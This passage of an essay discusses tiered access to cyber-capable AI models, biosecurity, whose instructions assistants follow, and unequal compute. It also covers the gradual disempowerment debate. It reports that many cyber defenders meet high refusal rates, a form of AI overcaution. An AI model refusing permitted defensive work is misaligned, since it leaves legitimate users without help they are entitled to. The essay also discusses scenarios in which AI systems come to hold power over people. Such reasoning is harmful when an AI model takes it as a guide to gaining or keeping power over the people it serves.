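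Developers have become more worried than the trial alone would justify. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements as of mid-2025 showed that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Hong's participants used some of the same models. The trial's range is consistent with a doubling but not a tripling, though Anthropic measured different tasks. By January 2026, Amodei thought that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making a weapon. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, describes a more modest test of 100 routine laboratory tasks. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, but models still fell short in places.

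### Access by tier

The best AI models can do dangerous work in computer security. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reported that approved participants could use Astra for authorised security testing from the first day.

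Under an arrangement called *tiered access*, the supplier offers most people a restricted assistant and gives stronger or less restricted versions to people it has checked. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each tier's model carried out advanced hacking requests in an internal August test, before Astra's release.

| Tier | Model | Requests completed |
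|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The Blue tier looks almost useless here because the test contained only advanced requests, and OpenAI intends Blue for work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Members of both tiers must prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models.

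OpenAI has since widened the gap. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that on 5 November the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, and would initially offer it to a small number of approved customers because of fears about misuse. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

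Much of the protection comes from limiting access to a small number of people. If 10,000 people had access to the top tier and one person in ten million was willing to attempt mass harm, the expected number of such people in the tier would be 0.001. The checks still matter because attackers would be unusually keen to apply or to steal a member's account.

Tiered access departs from giving everyone an equally capable assistant. Two people can make the same request and get different answers because the supplier trusts one of them more. An engineer at a large bank can probably prove that her work is legitimate more easily than a volunteer who maintains a free program, even though millions of people may depend on the volunteer's code.

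Restrictions meant to prevent misuse can also hinder professional defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers say the Blue tier's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. The best open models are about six or seven months behind on cyber tasks, so tiers may give defenders only about half a year's head start.

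Withholding specialised biological models may also protect people only temporarily. To limit misuse, some developers publish only part of how such a tool works. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, introduces a test of whether general AI agents can reconstruct these tools from the published information. The institute expects agents to get better at this.

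### The power to grant access

Critics of restriction reply that it creates a worse danger than it prevents. A company that decides who may use the strongest models keeps those models for itself, and a government can press it to approve some applicants and reject others. Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that people should probably worry substantially more about larger actors, such as states, using AI to seize power than about lone attackers. Drago and Laine oppose keeping advanced AI in few hands for the same reason.

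Bostrom's own remedy is an extreme form of restriction. He describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings for signs of danger, and officers can send a drone or the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He sets aside the objections to such surveillance, though he says they are serious. The surveillance might stop the apocalyptic residual, but whoever ran it could also use it to stop any opposition.

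Restrictions differ in how much power they transfer. If a developer's models refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, including the developer's own staff, nobody gains an advantage and ordinary users lose almost nothing. Screening DNA orders is similar. A tier that gives only approved users help with hacking transfers more power, because others want that help for honest reasons, such as checking the security of their own website. OpenAI currently sets the conditions and approves the applicants. An independent body that published its criteria and heard appeals would make this less arbitrary, but only a minority would still get the strongest assistant.

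### Software can be patched

In 2015, Altman hoped that many well-meaning people with AI would restrain the few who meant harm. This is most plausible for software, where a single fix for a flaw protects everyone who installs it. When GPT-5.6-Cyber found a serious flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, OpenAI told Google, which fixed it.

More capable defenders can repeat this on a large scale. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and that Mozilla has begun to release fixes. The model also helped researchers develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA puts the cost of that search at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 a flaw. An attacker could pay for a similar search, so defenders need to search first. Devices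 that nobody maintains stay exposed, a limit that also applies to Zuckerberg's promise of a cybersecurity expert for everyone.

Human bodies can't be sent updates the way software can. A pathogen spreads by itself, while Amodei points out that the response requires people to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for large populations very quickly. A billion law-abiding people with expert assistants can't cancel out one release, but they can prepare for it with cleaner air and early warning of the kind Buterin wants. In November 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to speed up work on vaccines and medicines, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But fitting buildings with filters takes years, far longer than the day it can take a new model to reach its users.

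Most cyberattacks matter because of the total damage from many incidents, and defenders can learn from the early ones, but with a disease that could kill millions, the chance of even one successful attack matters most. Wide access to AI that finds and fixes software flaws is therefore easier to justify than wide access to expert help with dangerous pathogens. A supplier can offer the first and refuse the second, at least while its safeguards hold. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on refusals, so once a model is good enough at biology, the safety of its release depends on controls over materials and on defences that are mostly not yet in place.

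## Who the principals are and how much each receives

OpenAI's tiers give some people a stronger assistant because the company trusts them. Far more people have a weaker one because they pay less or because their assistant takes instructions from someone else. The proposals differ widely on whom an assistant should serve and who should pay for it.

| Proposal | Principal | What the assistant follows | Supplier | Payer | Limits | What should keep the balance |
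|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Owners, governments and people with AI advisers | What the principal would want on reflection | Not specified | Not specified | Laws where attack is easier than defence | Aligned systems copy whatever works for unaligned ones |
| Open release | Anyone with the hardware or a host | Whatever the owner instructs or trains | A few developers, and hosting companies | Developers for training, users for running | Licences, and refusals that owners can remove | Many owners, most of them well-meaning |
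| Buterin | A person with their own or a shared computer | The owner's wishes | The developer of an open model | The owner | The owner approves risky actions | Defence gets ahead of attack |
| Drago and Laine | Each worker, later each owner of an agent | The owner's judgement and taste | Makers of customised models | Not settled; the agent's earnings go to its owner | AI may not own assets or run companies | People stay useful, and democracy gets stronger |
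| Meta | Each user, and small businesses | The user's goals | Meta | Meta for the free version, subscribers, later transaction fees | Meta's legal and safety rules | People direct most of the computing power |
| Krier | Each person, and the firms they deal with | The owner's wishes as they change | Competing companies | Users, with public or charitable money for basic agents | No help with crimes | Cheap bargaining, easy switching and courts |
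| Kapoor and colleagues | The individual user | The user alone | Suppliers independent of the platforms | Governments for models and computing; the rest is open | Clearinghouses check transactions | Competition law and portable data |
| South Korea | All citizens | The user, within the supplier's rules | Three groups of companies | Taxpayers and the companies | The suppliers' and the government's rules | Choice between the three groups |

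How to fund the assistants is the least settled part of the proposals. PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg's essay never mentions advertising, which brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter and pays for its computers. In most of the proposals, the balance of power also depends on things such as courts, competition law or a state willing to pay, which a loyal assistant can help its owner use but can't create.

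### A firm is a different kind of principal

Zuckerberg wants "as many people and businesses as possible" to have agents aligned with their goals. But the directors, managers, owners and staff of a business often disagree, and its assistant will follow whichever of them can give it orders.

Suppose a warehouse worker thinks her employer owes her £600 in overtime. When she asks the assistant on her work phone, it explains company policy. It can see her shift records, but it acts for her managers, who may also be using it to prepare the company's defence. Her own assistant acts for her but can't see those records. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) count access to tools and databases as part of an agent's quality, and expect whoever controls that access to become a gatekeeper. In this dispute, access to the records would probably help her more than a cleverer model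 would.

There is still a case for giving institutions assistants. A trade union with 50,000 members can pay for an expert agent that none of them could afford alone, and it can demand all their shift records together. But the members then have to make sure the agent works for them and not just for union officials. A council has the same problem, because its assistant should serve residents but takes instructions from staff.

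If every person and every institution gets an assistant, some people will control more than one. A founder who controls a company would direct both their own assistant and the company's, while someone who cleans its offices would direct only their own.

### People who cannot instruct an assistant

Every proposal needs a rule for people who can't give reliable instructions or have no safe way to give them. Zuckerberg describes his eight-year-old daughter writing code and making videos with AI, but he doesn't say whether a child's agent should follow the child or her parents. Malta avoids the question for younger children by setting a minimum age of 14. Usage data help little because OpenAI excludes people under 18 from its published breakdown of ChatGPT users.

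In the custody case, the two children may want something different from what either parent wants. If the father sets up their assistant, he can tell it to record every complaint about their mother. It would be better for the court to appoint an independent guardian to direct an assistant on the children's behalf. That assistant would serve the children's best interests and treat their wishes as evidence of those interests, so it would no longer be intent-aligned to them. Trust law already treats children's property this way.

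An adult with advanced dementia is harder to represent. His assistant could follow what he wrote ten years ago, the daughter who now manages his affairs, or the distress he shows when someone tries to move him out of his house. Christiano's idea of following a person's preferences on reflection offers an answer in principle, but nobody can ask the man whether the assistant has reconstructed his correctly. The daughter may be honest but also stand to inherit the house. Zuckerberg does not discuss people in this position. Fiduciary law is more useful here than intent alignment because it lets a court check the guardian's decisions.

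People in authoritarian states may go to prison for stating their wishes. A hosted assistant is dangerous for them if the government can read the conversations or block the service. An open model on a laptop is safer, if people can get the laptop and the police don't search it. Drago and Laine would restrict the AI available to totalitarian states, which would weaken those governments but could also leave their citizens with worse assistants. Zuckerberg supports export controls on chips and wants to spread American systems around the world, but he does not explain how people whose governments block Meta would use them.

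Future generations and animals can't be users. Zuckerberg doesn't mention animals, and his closest reference to future generations is a hope that towns near data centres will give the next generation reasons to stay. In the kind of bargaining Krier describes, a harm would count only if somebody's agent objected to it. A factory's agent could pay every living neighbour for the right to leave waste in the ground, and people born in 2100 would have no agent to object. Chickens would be protected only as far as some people were willing to pay on their behalf.

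Someone could appoint a public trustee to represent future generations, or a charity to represent farm animals. But the institution's assistant would still follow the people who run it, and neither future generations nor animals could dismiss those people for doing the job badly. Christiano wants to keep options open while humanity decides what it wants. This would protect later generations to some extent, but only if the people deciding now want to protect them.

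### One assistant each and very unequal shares

People who have an assistant may still receive very different amounts of help. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between whether someone can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. The number matters because a person with a thousand agents can pursue a thousand lines of enquiry at once, which is more like having a workforce than a better tool. Copies of the same agent soon start to duplicate each other's work, so the benefit grows more slowly than the number of agents, though a team of different agents can do better.

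Suppose 8 billion people share 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power equally, and 1,000 institutions share the other 80 per cent. Each person has 0.0000000025 per cent of the total, and an average institution has 0.08 per cent, or 32 million times as much. In general, if people's combined share is *s*, an average institution has

((1 − *s*) / *s*) × (8,000,000,000 / 1,000)

times as much as a person.

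| Share held by all people together | Average institution's share, as a multiple of one person's |
|---|---|
| 20% | 32 million |
| 50% | 8 million |
| 80% | 2 million |
| 99% | about 81,000 |

Even if people directed 80 per cent of the total, enough to meet Zuckerberg's standard of a significant majority, an average institution would have as much as 2 million people combined. His standard is about the total, so it is a poor guide to what any one person could do against a large organisation.

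An institution with 32 million times as much computing power as a person would not be 32 million times as powerful. A company in dispute with 10 million customers would have only 3.2 times as much computing power per customer as each customer had. If it divided its effort equally, it would win 57 per cent of evenly balanced cases in the simple model used earlier for Meta's superintelligent lawyers, with *r* at 0.25. But if it put everything into one case that would set a precedent for the rest, it would have about a 99 per cent chance of winning that case. The customers could respond by pooling their shares, if they could organise themselves before the hearing.

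Ownership of real computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its data don't cover every owner. Even if the remaining 29 per cent were divided equally among 8 billion people, the five companies would each own, on average, nearly 4 billion times as much as one person.

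Companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies rent much of their capacity to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, all with wide margins of error. A good deal of computing power lies outside these companies, but Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years.

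According to OpenAI's figures, it used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve customers. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in early 2026. If those users shared all of the computing power for customers equally, each would get about 84 seconds of one chip's time a day, and OpenAI's research and training would get roughly 900 million times as much as each user. Users benefit from the research when it leads to a better model, but OpenAI decides what to research and which results to release.

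The users are not equal either. Just over 50 million of them, or about one in 18, paid for a subscription, and Goodwin also reports more than 9 million paying business users. According to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, nearly 90 per cent of users live outside the United States and Canada, and OpenAI sells a cheaper plan in countries such as India for about $5 a month. A free assistant may be good enough for most tasks. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. They also expect people with few alternatives to rely on their agents most, so those people would suffer most from a poor answer or a service that stopped working.

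Guaranteeing everyone a minimum would therefore help a lot with tax forms and benefit claims, where a better assistant on the other side makes little difference, but less in lawsuits and negotiations. Making lawsuits and negotiations equal would require limiting how much computing power institutions could use, and whoever measured and rationed the world's supply would hold much of the central control that Drago, Laine and Zuckerberg want to avoid.

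### Drift without disobedience

Even a fair starting distribution might not last. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over institutions even if every AI system does what its principal asks. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, going on strike or shopping elsewhere. Drago and Laine argue that institutions also need people's work and money. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does the work, people have less power to steer institutions deliberately, and institutions need them less.

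Suppose a family court has a two-year backlog and uses AI to sort its cases. Waiting times fall, and parents are pleased. Lawyers' agents discover which wording the sorting system handles best and start using it. The justice ministry tells its own agent to cut costs, and the agent recommends replacing most hearings with written decisions. Every assistant has followed its instructions. After ten years, neither the parents nor the officials who nominally run the court can follow a case without an AI to explain it.

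Kulveit and colleagues see the same risk in culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, because it needed living people to spread it. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without many healthy believers.

Using one institution to correct another can also move the problem from one to the other. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would solve the immediate problem of lost wages. But citizens who once funded the government would then depend on its payments, so they would lose leverage over it and it would gain leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but decide less and less, and an extreme one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food.

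*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but disputes who would lose. Wages may disappear, but people own the capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Like Shulman in his exchange with Critch, the essay expects aligned advisers to warn leaders in time. On this view, aligned AI would far more readily concentrate power in a few people than take it from everyone. The essay guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

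That is a fairly persuasive objection to the claim about all of humanity. But it gives most people little reason to expect a say as well as an assistant, because they own little capital and run neither a government nor an AI company. Even owners may be less secure than the objection implies. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

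In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out conflict and include only feedback that makes things worse. People who feel threatened, he argues, organise, resist and change the course of a technology. He expects some of the largest disruptions to come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, perhaps before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that society would decline without resistance. But he goes too far in suggesting that the scenarios contain no meaningful opposition, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest at some length and fear that a state with automated police could stop it early. Parents angry about the family court could still win now, but they might find it much harder once the ministry no longer needed clerks who could refuse to cooperate.

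The change could begin before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, argues that workers will first compete with teams made up of people and AI assistants. Employers may prefer these teams if they work faster, even if their work reflects their members' values less well. The paper does not treat deferring to an assistant as harmful in itself. A lawyer loses nothing by accepting a correction to a date, but if she keeps sending aggressive letters she would never have written herself, she has begun to act on someone else's values.

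### What loyal assistants could restore

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that many of the problems of overseeing a government could be fixed if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. For example, if a family court stopped holding hearings, a father's assistant could explain the court's rules to him, find ten thousand other parents with the same complaint and draft a law to bring hearings back. Kulveit and colleagues also list faithful AI delegates among their remedies for gradual disempowerment, though they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

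Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks such assistants would help somewhat but not enough, because companies and states would have AI too. Companies now rely on human employees, so a clever customer can sometimes outwit a company's best employee. An automated company could buy far more thinking than the customer can. Its agents could also share information and pursue one plan, while the customers' agents would have to reconcile the wishes of people who disagree.

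The reply can still work if several other things are true. People's assistants have to be capable enough to notice what an institution is doing and honest enough to tell their owners unwelcome things. They have to be able to form coalitions quickly, which is easiest when their owners already want roughly the same thing. Suppliers and governments have to let them help with lawful opposition, even to those same suppliers and governments. The institution also has to be bound by something people control, such as a vote. A shareholder whose assistant warns her about a reckless board can vote to replace it, but a customer who gets the same warning can only stop doing business with the company.

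Platforms are the most promising place to start. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that owners of weaker agents may lose out, but asks whether this would be worse than existing inequality. It also argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. As Kapoor and colleagues noted, agents make it easier to leave a platform, but people would still have to deal with the tax office.

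Against a state, the reply depends largely on whether votes still influence the government. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal form for AI agents called the A-corp, answers the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could use that power to redistribute the gains to workers who lose their jobs, or to everyone. People will probably keep the legal right to vote for a long time, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments may have less need to respect the result. An assistant that helps its owner vote wisely doesn't change how much governments need to respect it.

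The critics also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond as it appears, which is true if people can recognise it while they still have leverage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* recommends tracking how much AI depends on people as well as how capable it is, and securing binding commitments about future terms while people can still halt the transition. A government that still needs its citizens' taxes and cooperation has a reason to write their rights to hearings, computing power and income into law. Once it needs neither, citizens may have nothing to offer in exchange for what they have lost, even if their assistants can describe the loss exactly.
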